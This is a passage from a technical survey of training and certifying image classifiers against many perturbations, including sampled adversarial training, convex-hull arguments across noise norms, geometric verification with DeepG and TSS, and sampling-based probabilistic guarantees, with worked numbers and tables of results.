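Here $s_1, s_2, \dots$ are the most recent training steps that used attack $v$, up to a fixed number. $\ell_j$ is the logarithm of the loss at step $s_j$, bars denote means, and $w_v$ is an importance weight that the developer sets. The fraction is the slope of a straight line fitted to these log losses. If CAS used blur at steps 100, 120 and 140 and the loss went from 2.0 to 1.9 to 1.8, the slope is about −0.0026, so with a weight of 1 the reward is 0.0026. Because the measure uses logarithms, halving a large loss counts the same as halving a small one. This part of an attack's reward is zero until the attack has two recorded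 uses.

The second part gives credit or blame for effects on the other attacks:

$$R_v^{\mathrm{tradeoff}} = \sum_{k \neq v} w_k\,\frac{n_{v,k}}{\sum_j n_{j,k}}\,\log\frac{L_k^{\mathrm{prev}}}{L_k^{\mathrm{curr}}}$$

For every other attack $k$ that CAS has used at least twice, it compares the loss at the last two uses, $L_k^{\mathrm{prev}}$ and $L_k^{\mathrm{curr}}$. It divides the change among the attacks used in between, in proportion to the number of times $n_{v,k}$ it used each attack $v$. Suppose the loss under fog fell from 1.6 to 1.4 over ten batches, three of which used blur. Blur gets a reward of $0.3 \times \log(1.6/1.4)$, or about 0.04. If the loss under fog had risen, blur would have lost reward. This method assigns credit crudely, because if blur helped and JPEG compression hurt during those ten batches, both would share in the net improvement.

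CAS then turns the reward into a score and adds a bonus for attacks that it has seldom tried:

$$\tilde R_v = \exp(\alpha R_v) + \sqrt{\frac{2\log\sum_j N_j}{N_v}}$$

$N_v$ counts the uses of attack $v$ so far, and $\alpha$, which Wang and colleagues set to 10, controls how strongly rewards affect the score. The second term comes from the upper confidence bound method for bandits, and it gives a larger bonus to options that have been tried less often. After 2,000 batches, an attack that CAS has used 50 times gets a bonus of 0.55, and one used 200 times gets 0.28. If both attacks have a reward of zero, the exponential term is 1 for each, so their scores would be 1.55 and 1.28.

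The probability of drawing attack $v$ for the next batch is its share of the weighted scores:

$$\pi_v = \frac{\tilde R_v\, w_v}{\sum_j \tilde R_j\, w_j}$$

After the draw, CAS runs the chosen attack and updates the model on a mixed loss, with eight ninths of the weight on the altered images and one ninth on the originals. It then records the new loss under that attack and recalculates the rewards before the next draw.

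### CAS against random sampling on 21 attacks

Wang and colleagues tested CAS by taking a CIFAR-10 model already adversarially trained on L-infinity noise and fine-tuning it for ten epochs. The list had three noise attacks, one per norm, and 18 others that they classified as semantic. Each noise attack had a weight of 6 and each semantic attack a weight of 1, so the two groups counted equally in the overall score.

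The comparison included SAT, E-AT's rule extended to the whole list, a fixed rotation through the attacks, avg, and PCGrad, which computes the gradient for every attack and adjusts those that conflict. The accuracies are means of five runs, and the weighted column also gives the standard deviation. Times are averages over CIFAR-10 and two other datasets.

| Method | Weighted robust accuracy | Noise | Semantic | Time |
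|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 33.5% | 31.1% | 35.9% | – |
| Fixed order | 51.2% ± 0.2 | 54.0% | 48.5% | 2,375 s |
| SAT | 51.4% ± 0.4 | 53.8% | 49.0% | 2,387 s |
| E-AT | 51.5% ± 0.3 | 52.9% | 50.1% | 2,391 s |
| Avg | 51.5% ± 0.2 | 53.5% | 49.5% | 47,241 s |
| PCGrad | 52.1% ± 0.2 | 53.8% | 50.4% | 47,824 s |
| CAS | 51.8% ± 0.4 | 52.9% | 50.7% | 2,408 s |

The result is good evidence for the list and for sampling from it. Every method added about 18 points, and SAT did as well as avg in 40 minutes instead of 13 hours. The result is much weaker evidence for CAS, which beat SAT by only 0.4 points, about as much as either method varies from run to run. CAS mostly shifted robustness between the groups, gaining 1.7 points on semantic attacks and losing 0.9 on noise. It did have the highest accuracy on unaltered images, 85.3% compared with 84.6% for SAT.

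CAS made a clearer difference on SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, where the developers gave the extra weight to snow, blur and fog. CAS scored 57.8% and SAT scored 55.9%, with standard deviations of about 0.7. CAS fell to 55.8% without the reward for effects on other attacks, so that reward probably accounts for the gain.

The weights matter more than the choice between CAS and SAT. When Wang and colleagues raised the weight of each noise attack from 1 to 12 on CIFAR-10, accuracy on noise rose from 50.4% to 53.2%, and accuracy on semantic attacks fell from 53.0% to 49.2%, a drop ten times the size of CAS's lead over SAT. The developers, rather than the algorithm, set the weight of L1 noise at six times that of fog, based on an imagined attacker who can manipulate pixels precisely. They then used the same weights to score the result.

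Setting the strength of the attacks also required judgement. Wang and colleagues adjusted the semantic attacks until most of them reduced the original model's accuracy to between 20% and 60%. This makes the attacks usefully difficult, but it bases their strength on one model's accuracy rather than on how much snow or warping a person can see through.

A more serious problem for a claim about coverage is that the main experiment tested the models on the same 21 attacks they had trained on. A separate test on MultiRobustBench, a benchmark that covers several attacks at different strengths, only partly addresses this problem. CAS beat the rival method on one of four network types and did slightly worse on the other three, though it used far less computation on two of those three. Testing at other strengths helps check whether a model has merely learned one setting, but it can't show that the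 21 types represent the rest of the transformation space.

### Why random choice failed in an earlier comparison

In 2020, Laidlaw and colleagues had found something very different on CIFAR-10. They trained models on L-infinity noise, L2 noise, warping and recolouring, either choosing an attack at random at each step or using the avg or max strategy. The last column below is the unweighted mean of the four robust accuracies.

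| Strategy | L-infinity | L2 | Warping | Recolouring | Union | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 22.0% | 23.4% | 1.2% | 46.9% | 0.7% | 23.4% |
| Avg | 39.9% | 39.6% | 20.3% | 64.8% | 14.7% | 41.2% |
| Max | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 21.4% | 40.0% |

Random choice produced almost no union accuracy, mainly because the model barely learned to resist warping. A model can learn to do so, since one trained on warping alone scored 53.9% against it. Even a model trained only on L-infinity noise scored 4.8% under warping, four times as much as the model trained on warping at random intervals. Results were similarly poor on ImageNet-100, where random choice was the only one of the three strategies that Laidlaw and colleagues could feasibly run. Accuracy under warping was 1.4% and union accuracy was 0.9%.

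Part of the conflict with the CAS results comes from the scoring, since failing badly on one attack sharply lowers union accuracy but barely changes an average over 21 attacks. The means for avg and max, for example, differ by about one point, but max is almost seven points ahead in union accuracy. Wang and colleagues' main comparison gives only averages, so a model in their table could be failing badly on one or two attacks.

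Scoring can't be the whole explanation, because random choice was also about 18 points behind avg on the mean, while the two were level in Wang and colleagues' experiment. The experiments also differed in that Laidlaw and colleagues trained from scratch for 100 epochs, while Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model that was already fairly robust, which plausibly helps when the attack keeps changing. Wang and colleagues report that all their methods were unstable for roughly the first six epochs of fine-tuning, and attribute this to a loss surface that is still rough and to conflicts between attacks. Croce and Hein found that their fine-tuning gave poor results on a model without any adversarial training.

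But random sampling can still work when a model is trained from scratch. In Croce and Hein's experiment, SAT reached 40.4% union accuracy from scratch, level with avg. Their list contained only noise in three norms, and those attacks have a good deal in common, since training on L2 noise alone gave a union accuracy of 20.9%. Laidlaw and colleagues' list was more varied. Their model trained only on warping scored 0.1% under L-infinity noise and 0.2% under L2 noise, so a batch of warped images probably did little for robustness to noise and may have undone some of what the model had learned from earlier batches. The most likely explanation is that random sampling struggles when the list is varied and the model starts with no robustness. The experiments also differed in network, batch size and noise limits, so this remains a conjecture.

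This is worrying for the sampled-list position, because a list is meant to provide variety. Starting from a robust model may solve the problem, but averages can't show whether it does. Even the convergence proof for CAS shows only that training approaches the minimum of a weighted average of the attack losses, and it assumes a much simpler loss than a neural network has. For security, the useful experiment would be to fine-tune the same robust model on all 21 attacks with SAT, CAS and max, then compare union accuracy. Wang and colleagues did not test max, but it runs the same attacks as avg, so by their timings it should take about 13 hours.

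## The case for a small set that provably covers the rest

Training on a list of 21 attacks supports a claim about those 21 attacks. Under a stricter standard, a selection is acceptable only if someone has proved that robustness to it implies robustness to a larger set. Such a selection can be very small, because its justification doesn't depend on how varied the attacks are.

Two arguments that a small set can cover the rest are well developed. The first is that, for some models, resisting noise in two norms is enough to resist noise in every norm between them. The second applies to transformations with few parameters, such as rotation, and combines a grid of settings with a limit on how much can change from one grid point to the next.

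### Two noise limits and the region between them

Take a linear classifier, which adds up the pixel values with weights $w$ and chooses between two classes by the sign of the result. Let $\delta_1$ be noise from an L1 ball and $\delta_2$ noise from an L-infinity ball. A mixture of the two, with a share $t$ of the first, changes the classifier's score by

$$w\cdot\big(t\,\delta_1 + (1-t)\,\delta_2\big) = t\,(w\cdot\delta_1) + (1-t)\,(w\cdot\delta_2)$$

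The effect of a mixture of $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ on a linear classifier's score is a weighted average of their separate effects, so if neither can flip the answer, no mixture of them can. These mixtures make up the convex hull of the two balls. A linear classifier that is robust to both balls is therefore robust to the whole hull, including perturbations that were not used in training.

Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial $l_p$-perturbations for $p\geq 1$*, worked out how much the hull adds. They calculated the largest L2 ball that fits inside the union of the two balls, and the largest that fits inside the hull. For images made of $d$ numbers, with radii $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_\infty$ and neither ball containing the other, the two L2 radii are

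$$r_{\text{union}} = \sqrt{\epsilon_\infty^2 + \frac{(\epsilon_1-\epsilon_\infty)^2}{d-1}}, \qquad r_{\text{hull}} = \frac{\epsilon_1}{\sqrt{\epsilon_1/\epsilon_\infty - \alpha + \alpha^2}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the fractional part of $\epsilon_1/\epsilon_\infty$.

A CIFAR-10 image has $d = 3{,}072$, and common limits are $\epsilon_1 = 12$ and $\epsilon_\infty = 8/255$, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The formula gives a radius of $\sqrt{0.00098 + 0.04665}$, or about 0.22, for the union. For the hull, $\epsilon_1/\epsilon_\infty$ is 382.5 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, so the radius is $12/\sqrt{382.25}$, or about 0.61. An L2 ball with the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 0.5 therefore fits inside the hull but not the union.

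The union guarantees only a small L2 radius because some alterations with a small L2 norm fall just outside both balls. For example, if one value in an image changes by 8 steps on the 0 to 255 scale and each of the other 3,071 changes by about one step, the altered image is at an L2 distance of only 0.22 from the original. The union's radius shrinks as images get larger. With the same two limits and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, it would be just 0.04, while the hull's radius would still be 0.61 because it is roughly $\sqrt{\epsilon_1\epsilon_\infty}$ and does not depend on $d$.

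### From linear classifiers to networks

Many neural networks are piecewise linear. A network built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, divides the space of images into regions and computes a linear function within each, so the hull argument applies inside the region around a given image. Croce and Hein's theorem for networks uses the same formula but replaces each radius with the distance, in that norm, to the nearest border of the region or the nearest point where the answer changes. The guarantee therefore covers only tiny perturbations when the region is tiny.

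Croce and Hein therefore added a penalty to training that pushes both kinds of border away from the training images, measured in L1 and L-infinity. On CIFAR-10 they used much smaller limits than those above: 2 for L1, 0.1 for L2 and 2/255 for L-infinity. This network classified 53.0% of unaltered images correctly, and they could prove 35.4% safe in all three balls. A network adversarially trained on the three norms classified 64.6% of unaltered images correctly and withstood their attacks on 42.9%, but they could prove nothing about it. They used the hull theorem to guide the training, but obtained the proofs with existing verification methods that checked each ball.

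Croce and Hein conjectured in 2021 that the hull result holds approximately for ordinary networks at the larger limits normally used, but this has not been proven. E-AT omits L2 attacks on that assumption. Their fine-tuning experiment supports the conjecture. E-AT reached 68.1% accuracy under L2 noise of radius 0.5, while four methods that did train on L2 noise scored between 67.0% and 68.4%. The model already scored 59.8% before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning accounts for only part of that robustness.

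This argument depends on linearity. Tramèr and Boneh proved that, for a linear classifier, robustness to two kinds of Lp noise implies robustness to scaled-down mixtures of them, and they extended the proof to models that are linear throughout both Lp balls. They also constructed a classification task in which a non-linear model can resist L1 and L-infinity noise separately, but no model can resist the mixtures. The argument also fails for noise combined with rotation, even with a linear classifier.

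### A grid with a limit on smoothness

A limit on how fast the loss changes rules out bad angles hidden between grid points. Suppose the loss $\ell$ changes by at most $K$ per unit of the transformation parameter $\kappa$, and every allowed setting lies within $r$ of a grid point $\kappa_i$. Then

$$\max_{\kappa}\,\ell(\kappa) \;\le\; \max_{i}\,\ell(\kappa_i) + K r$$

because the loss at any setting exceeds the loss at its nearest grid point by at most $Kr$. Mathematicians call $K$ a Lipschitz constant.

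As an invented example, suppose rotations go up to 30 degrees either way and the grid has a point every 2 degrees, so $r$ is 1 degree. If the highest loss on the grid is 0.4 and $K$ is 0.05 per degree, the loss is at most 0.45 at every angle. With cross-entropy loss, any value below $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ means the model gives the correct class a probability above one half, so checking the 31 grid angles would be enough to guarantee the right answer across the whole range. If $K$ were 0.5 per degree, the bound would be 0.9, which is too high to guarantee the right answer, and the grid would need a point roughly every 1.2 degrees.

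This would be an ideal justification for a training selection, since a developer could train on the grid and cover the angles in between without training on them. But a useful $K$ is hard to find, because a limit that provably holds for a whole deep network tends to be so large that the grid would have to be impractically fine.

*Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* (2023) applies the idea to whole ImageNet classifiers, including vision transformers. Its search over combined geometric transformations is guaranteed to converge. This guarantee is weaker than the bound above because, without a known $K$, nobody can tell how close the search is to converging when it stops. The methods that give firm proofs instead apply the smoothness limit to the pixels, which change under rotation according to a formula, and handle the network separately.

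### DeepG: straight lines around each pixel

*Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepG, a verification system that relies on how software rotates images with bilinear interpolation. For each pixel of the new image, the software finds the matching point in the original and blends the four pixel values around it. The new value therefore changes continuously with the angle, and DeepG can compute a limit on how fast it changes.

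One DeepG example follows a single pixel of an MNIST digit as the digit rotates from 0 to 45 degrees, or about 0.79 radians. DeepG first computes the pixel's value at five angles from 0.1 to 0.7 radians, which gives 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44. It then fits a line that stays as close as possible to these values without rising above any of them. The result is $1.07 - 0.90\varphi$ for angle $\varphi$.

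This line could still be too high between the samples, so DeepG applies the grid bound to the gap between the line and the true value. It evaluates the gap at the centre of each piece of the range, adds the slope limit times half the piece's width, and keeps splitting the worst piece until the result is precise enough. Here the line is too high by at most 0.08, plus a tolerance of 0.02, so DeepG lowers it to $0.97 - 0.90\varphi$, which is below the true value at every angle. It finds an upper line the same way.

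The lines for all the pixels enclose a region that contains every rotated version of the image and many other images. A separate program tries to prove that the network gives the right answer for every image in the region. If the program fails, the original image remains undecided, because the failure may come from an image in the region that isn't a rotation of it.

Balunović and colleagues tested 100 images per dataset. The last column gives the share certified among images that the network already classified correctly.

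| Transformation | Correct when unaltered | Random attack succeeded | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation ±30° | 99.1% | 0.0% | 87.8% |
| MNIST, shift ±2 pixels each way | 99.1% | 1.0% | 77.0% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±10° | 71.2% | 10.8% | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±2° and shear ±2% | 68.5% | 5.6% | 54.2% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±1°, scaling ±1%, slight brightness and contrast changes | 73.2% | 3.8% | 54.4% |

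In the last row, DeepG could not settle almost half of the images, even though a viewer would hardly notice the changes and 100 random tries per image rarely found an error. Combining transformations makes the region looser, and the proof fails long before the transformations become severe.

The proof also comes after training, so the developer has to choose the training perturbations without it. Balunović and colleagues compared several training choices for MNIST shifts of up to two pixels. DeepG certified 12.0% of images for a network with ordinary training, 20.2% after adversarial training on L-infinity noise, 46.5% after training on random shifts, and 77.0% after training on both. Adding noise helped even though the proof covered only shifts, probably because the slack in the region resembles noise.

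### TSS: a grid of images and a smoothed classifier

DeepG has to follow its region through every layer of the network, which becomes difficult for large networks. Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *TSS*, avoided this with randomized smoothing. A smoothed classifier adds random Gaussian noise to the input many times and returns the class that the underlying network chooses most often. If the top class has a probability of at least $p_A$ and every other class at most $p_B$, the answer provably stays the same for any change with an L2 size below

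$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the noise level and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, $R$ is about 0.64.

To certify rotations, TSS rotates the image to each angle on a grid and computes $R$ at each one. It then must show that every angle in between produces an image within distance $R$ of a grid image. A second, finer grid measures those distances, and a slope limit covers the angles between its points. In one CIFAR-10 setting, the coarse grid had 556 angles and the fine grid had 200 points in each gap, for about 110,000 angles in total. The fine grid requires only image arithmetic and took under two seconds per image. The network runs only on the 556 coarse images, though with up to 10,000 noisy copies of each. Because TSS estimates the probabilities from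 those copies, its certificates have a 0.1% chance of error.

Li and colleagues tested 500 images per dataset. The DeepG figures here are percentages of all images, so the 87.8% in the previous table becomes 62.5%.

| Transformation | TSS certified | DeepG certified | TSS under attack | Ordinary model under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±10° | 70.6% | 62.5% | 76.4% | 65.4% |
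| CIFAR-10, rotation ±30° | 63.6% | 10.6% | 69.4% | 21.4% |
| CIFAR-10, scaling ±30% | 58.8% | 0.0% | 67.0% | 51.2% |
| ImageNet, rotation ±30° | 30.4% | – | 37.8% | 37.0% |
| ImageNet, scaling ±30% | 26.4% | – | 36.4% | 49.8% |

On CIFAR-10 this is a large improvement, and the certified accuracy is close to the accuracy under attack, so the proofs cover most of the inputs that survive the attacks. On ImageNet, smoothing and its training reduce accuracy so much that the ordinary model withstood the rotation attacks about as well as TSS and the scaling attacks much better. A developer who cares more about actual errors than guarantees might reasonably prefer the ordinary model. A stronger attack could still lower that model's accuracy, but it can't push TSS below the certified level (apart from that small chance of error).

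### Faster proofs and camera movements

Later work has mostly improved DeepG. In *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024) replaced each single line with several connected pieces that fit the pixel's curve more tightly. Their method settled up to 32% more cases than earlier methods.

*Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) introduces Super-DeepG, a much faster version of the method. It replaces the repeated splitting with one fixed grid, fine enough to match DeepG's precision, and processes all the pixels in parallel on a graphics processor. For MNIST rotations of up to 30 degrees, the time per image fell from 211 seconds to 0.4. Some of that speedup comes from the hardware, since DeepG can't use a graphics processor and ran on an ordinary processor. Super-DeepG certified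 98 of 100 images, all of those the network classified correctly to begin with. For CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 10 degrees, it certified 65% of images, out of the 74% that the network classified correctly when unaltered.

The problem is close to solved for one parameter and a small network, but larger images remain hard. On TinyImageNet, a 200-class dataset of small photographs, Super-DeepG certified 18% of images for rotations of up to 5 degrees, on a network that had no geometric training.

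Tilting or moving a camera in three dimensions changes the perspective in ways that rotating and scaling a flat image can't reproduce. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) extends the method to these changes and tests six camera movements on standard benchmark networks. On CIFAR-10, 69% of cases were provably robust when the camera rolled by up to 5 degrees, which is equivalent to rotating the image. Only 10% were provably robust when it pitched up or down by the same amount, and 7% when it turned sideways. For networks that recognise German traffic signs, no cases were provably robust under any of the six movements. Some of those cases may be undecided rather than unsafe, because 178 checks ran out of time.

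### Certified training on several norms

Networks can also be trained to be easier to verify. Certified training replaces the loss on one attacked image with a bound on the loss over a region of inputs. The simplest version starts with a range for every pixel and computes the resulting range for every unit, layer by layer, up to the class scores. The image is certified if the lowest score in the correct class's range is above the highest score in every other class's range.

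Most such methods target one norm. *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (Jiang, Cheung and Singh, 2024) trains on L2 and L-infinity noise together, using a framework called CURE. Three of its variants are certified versions of earlier strategies. "Joint" corresponds to avg, "max" corresponds to the strategy of the same name, and "random" applies L2 to one half of the batch and L-infinity to the other. The full version starts from "max" and adds two techniques. One encourages the safety margins under the two norms to be similar on images where the network is already certified robust. The other keeps the parts of an ordinary training update that point in the same direction as the certified update.

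The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, with radii of 8/255 for L-infinity, 0.5 for L2 and 1 for L1.

| Training | Unaltered | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity only | 51.8% | 36.3% | 6.0% | 3.8% | 3.5% |
| L2 only | 78.6% | 0.0% | 56.5% | 75.8% | 0.0% |
| Joint | 51.3% | 23.9% | 34.0% | 38.6% | 21.4% |
| Max | 51.5% | 33.9% | 19.5% | 21.6% | 16.8% |
| Random | 53.0% | 28.9% | 28.0% | 34.6% | 24.0% |
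| Full, from scratch | 49.5% | 34.2% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 26.3% |
| Full, fine-tuned | 40.2% | 30.2% | 30.8% | 34.8% | 29.3% |

A certificate for one norm is no substitute for certificates for the others, and training on two norms raised union accuracy from 3.5% to between 17% and 29%. L1 noise was not part of the training, yet the full versions certified about a third of images against it. The hull argument doesn't explain this, because even for a linear classifier, these L2 and L-infinity balls would guarantee an L1 radius of only 0.5, half of what the test required. Whether two norms cover a third depends heavily on the radii. E-AT's pair of norms would not have been enough either, since with an L1 radius of 1, the hull guarantees an L2 radius of $\sqrt{1 \times 8/255}$, or about 0.18, well short of 0.5.

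Jiang and colleagues also certified the networks against geometric changes that they had not trained on. Averaged over three tests with small rotations and combinations of other changes, the share of CIFAR-10 images certified was 28.1% after L-infinity training and between 32.0% and 34.9% for the four from-scratch versions of CURE. These are measurements of particular networks, and no theorem links robustness to the training noise with robustness to rotation.

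The percentages may also be too low, because Jiang and colleagues used FGV, a fast verifier that Cohen and colleagues found to be imprecise on networks not trained specifically for it. On one CIFAR-10 network, FGV never certified more than 23% of images against rotation, while Super-DeepG certified 65%.

### Many parameters and missing formulas

The obvious objection to grids is that they grow with each added parameter. Super-DeepG took 0.4 seconds per MNIST image to cover sixty one-degree intervals. If every combination of intervals took as long as one of those intervals, three parameters with sixty intervals each would take 24 minutes per image, four would take a day, and six would take about ten years.

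Li and colleagues reasonably reply that common semantic attacks have few parameters, such as one angle for rotation and one factor for scaling. Gradient search, the usual attack, also does badly in these cases, so a grid is most useful there.

Some combinations of transformations don't need a grid. Blurring an image twice is the same as blurring it once by a larger amount, and Li and colleagues showed that blur, shifts, brightness and contrast can merge in a similar way, even when combined. Their method, TSS, can therefore smooth over the transformation's parameters instead of adding noise to the pixels. It certified 32.8% of ImageNet images against all four at once, with shifts of up to 10 pixels and brightness and contrast changes of up to 20%.

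The reply works only for transformations that a short formula can describe. Real fog and changing daylight have no such formula, so a proof could cover only a trained generator's imitations of them.

Even for rotation, the proof covers only one way of computing the rotated image. TSS certifies rotation with bilinear interpolation and blacks out everything outside the largest circle that fits in the image. A photograph from a tilted camera has real scenery in the corners, so the certificate doesn't cover it.

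## The case for random sampling with a statistical guarantee

Grids become too large to evaluate after a few parameters, and the proofs that use them need a formula for every transformation. Random sampling needs only a program that generates random transformations, such as one that adds random amounts of fog, blur and compression. The developer fixes the program's probability distribution $P$, tests the model on a sample, and bounds the probability of drawing a transformation on which the model fails. (Stochastic adversarial training also uses randomness, but only to choose which attack to run.) The developer can show that failures are rare under $P$, but cannot make any claim about the worst case.

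If $T_\kappa(x)$ is the image $x$ after a transformation with setting $\kappa$, the failure rate of a model $f_\theta$ is

$$V(\theta) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D},\;\kappa\sim P}\left[f_\theta(T_\kappa(x)) \neq y\right]$$

### Why 299 samples are enough

Suppose the failure rate is at least $\epsilon$. A random image with a random transformation then passes with probability at most $1-\epsilon$, and $N$ independent ones all pass with probability at most $(1-\epsilon)^N$. To push that probability down to $\beta$, the developer needs

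$$N \ge \frac{\ln \beta}{\ln(1-\epsilon)}$$

With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the right-hand side is 298.07, so 299 samples without a failure show, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1%.

The number of draws doesn't depend on the number of parameters. An elastic warp with 100,352 parameters needs the same 299 draws as a rotation with one, because the test only measures how common failures are, which doesn't require locating them. Similarly, the sample size an opinion poll needs hardly depends on the size of the country.

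A classifier that is wrong on 10% of ordinary photographs has almost no chance of passing 299 tests in a row. Its developer can test only images that the model classifies correctly when unaltered, or allow some failures and draw more samples. Allowing one failure raises the required number of samples from 299 to 473.

### Why the samples must be fresh

The calculation assumes that nobody used the samples to choose the model. If the developer trains on the 299 samples first, a large network can fit all of them and still fail on almost all others, so passing all 299 would be no evidence of robustness.

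Milder forms of reuse also weaken the result. Suppose a developer tests 20 successive versions of a model, drawing new samples each time, and every version has a failure rate of exactly 1%. The chance that at least one passes is 64%. To choose safely among 100 candidates tested on the same samples, the developer has to divide $\beta$ by 100, which raises $N$ from 299 to 757.

In principle, the developer could treat training as a choice among all possible parameter settings. A network with a million 32-bit parameters has $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ settings, so the same correction would require about 2.2 billion samples. Testing on fresh samples after training requires far fewer.

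### What the scenario approach adds for convex problems

For one class of problems, the training samples can supply the guarantee themselves. Campi and Garatti (2008), in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, studied problems with infinitely many constraints, one for each value of an uncertain quantity. The scenario approach draws $N$ of these constraints at random and finds the best solution that satisfies them all. If the problem is convex and has $d$ variables, the solution $\theta_N$ obeys

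$$\Pr\left[V(\theta_N) > \epsilon\right] \le \Pr\left[B < d\right]$$

$V$ is now the probability that the solution violates a new random constraint, and $B$ is the number of failures in $N$ independent trials that each fail with probability $\epsilon$. With one variable, the right-hand side is the probability of no failures, $(1-\epsilon)^N$, as in the basic test.

The result depends on how few of the sampled constraints determine the solution. In a convex problem with $d$ variables, at most $d$ of them do, and removing any of the others leaves the solution unchanged. Those others therefore behave much like fresh tests. Campi and Garatti give the example of fitting the narrowest possible strip around 1,650 random points in a plane. A strip has three variables (height, slope and width), and with 99.999% confidence it contains at least 99% of the distribution the points came from. With ten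 variables, the same guarantee requires 2,942 samples. Separately testing a solution already chosen would require 1,146 fresh samples for the same guarantee.

Engineers still use the approach for convex control problems, as in *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026). But the loss of a neural network is not convex in its parameters. *Stable and Robust LQR Design via Scenario Approach* (2020) explains that without convexity, the number of constraints that support the solution can't be bounded in advance, so the guarantee is lost. Even if the formula did apply, a network with a million parameters would need about 100 million samples for a meaningful 1% bound.

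A later method, Pick-To-Learn, bases its guarantee on the number of training examples it needs instead of the number of parameters. As *Sample Compression Unleashed* (2024) describes it, the procedure tests the model on the whole dataset, adds the example with the highest loss to a small training set, retrains on that set, and repeats. A bound from scenario theory then applies to any kind of model, provided the model makes no errors on the examples outside the small set. This condition is difficult to meet when the data include hard perturbations.

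### Training a model to withstand most perturbations

The basic test evaluates a finished model. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, turned the same idea into a training objective. They chose a tolerance $\rho$ and counted an image as a failure only if more than that share of its random perturbations $\delta$ caused an error:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\mathbf{1}\left\{\Pr_{\delta\sim P}\left[f_\theta(x+\delta)\neq y\right] > \rho\right\}\right]$$

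With $\rho = 0.01$, the model has to withstand at least 99% of the perturbations of an image. Since each image counts as 0 or 1, this objective gives no useful gradient, so Robey and colleagues moved from errors to losses. Their target became the smallest number that the loss $\ell$ exceeds with probability at most $\rho$. That is also hard to optimise, and the algorithm minimises an upper bound borrowed from finance, the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the mean loss over the worst share $\rho$ of perturbations:

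$$\mathrm{CVaR} = \min_\alpha\left\{\alpha + \frac{1}{\rho}\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim P}\left[\max(\ell(\delta) - \alpha,\, 0)\right]\right\}$$

Suppose an image has 100 equally likely perturbations. The loss is 0.2 for 95 of them and 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for the other five. The mean loss is 0.34 and the worst is 5. With $\rho = 0.05$, the target is 0.2 because it excludes the five largest losses, while CVaR is the mean of those five, which is 3. The algorithm uses CVaR, so it is much more conservative than the definition it approximates. For each image, it draws random perturbations, adjusts $\alpha$, and updates the network using only the perturbations whose loss exceeds $\alpha$.

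On CIFAR-10, Robey and colleagues drew uniform random noise from the L-infinity ball of radius 8/255. The fourth column gives the share of images that the model classified correctly under at least 99% of the noise samples.

| Training | Unaltered | Random noise | Right on 99% of noise | Gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 91.3% | 79.2% | 1.3% |
| Random augmentation | 94.2% | 91.2% | 79.2% | 1.1% |
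| Adversarial (PGD) | 84.4% | 84.2% | 82.3% | 47.1% |
| Probabilistically robust | 93.8% | 93.8% | 88.6% | 0.7% |

The method scored best on the measure it was designed for and barely reduced accuracy on unaltered images, while adversarial training reduced it by ten points. But the method was useless against a gradient attack. For at least 87% of the test images, the model was correct under 99% of the random noise, yet the attack found a perturbation inside the same ball that caused an error.

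High dimension explains both halves of that result. Inside an L2 ball in $d$ dimensions, a random perturbation typically has only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its length in the direction that hurts a linear classifier, while an attacker can put all of it there. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, the random perturbation is about 55 times less effective. Robey and colleagues proved that, for linear classifiers separating two bell-shaped clusters of data, the accuracy lost to robustness shrinks like $1/\sqrt{d}$ for any $\rho$ above zero but doesn't shrink at $\rho = 0$. They see this as evidence that adversarial training gives up too much accuracy to protect against a few rare events. It is equally a reason to expect robustness to random noise to require little loss of accuracy and to be weak evidence of robustness to an attacker.

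Training for random perturbations may also not be the best way to withstand them. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods using 229 models on seven datasets. In most cases, adversarial training did better than the methods designed for random perturbations, even against random perturbations, though those methods kept higher accuracy on unaltered images. This seems to conflict with the table above, but much of the probabilistically robust model's lead there comes from its accuracy on unaltered images. Dividing the fourth column by the second suggests that the adversarially trained model kept about 98% of its correct answers and the probabilistically robust one about 94%.

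In a newer method, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, start from a lower bound on the probability that a model withstands a random perturbation. The bound looks complicated, but most of its terms cancel. A wrong answer means that the correct class has a probability of at most one half, and so a cross-entropy loss of at least $\log 2$. The bound therefore implies

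$$\Pr[\text{failure}] \le \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim P}[\ell(\delta)]}{\log 2}$$

A mean loss of 0.0069 under random noise would guarantee a failure rate of at most 1%. To strengthen the guarantee, they train on sampled adversarial examples and give less weight to those with an extreme loss, which they describe as a scaled form of adversarial training. They found that this consistently improved robustness to random perturbations. In its exact form, however, their objective reduces to the mean loss under random noise, because the weights cancel the effect of the adversarial sampling. Plain augmentation minimises the same mean, so any advantage over it must come from how the method estimates that mean.

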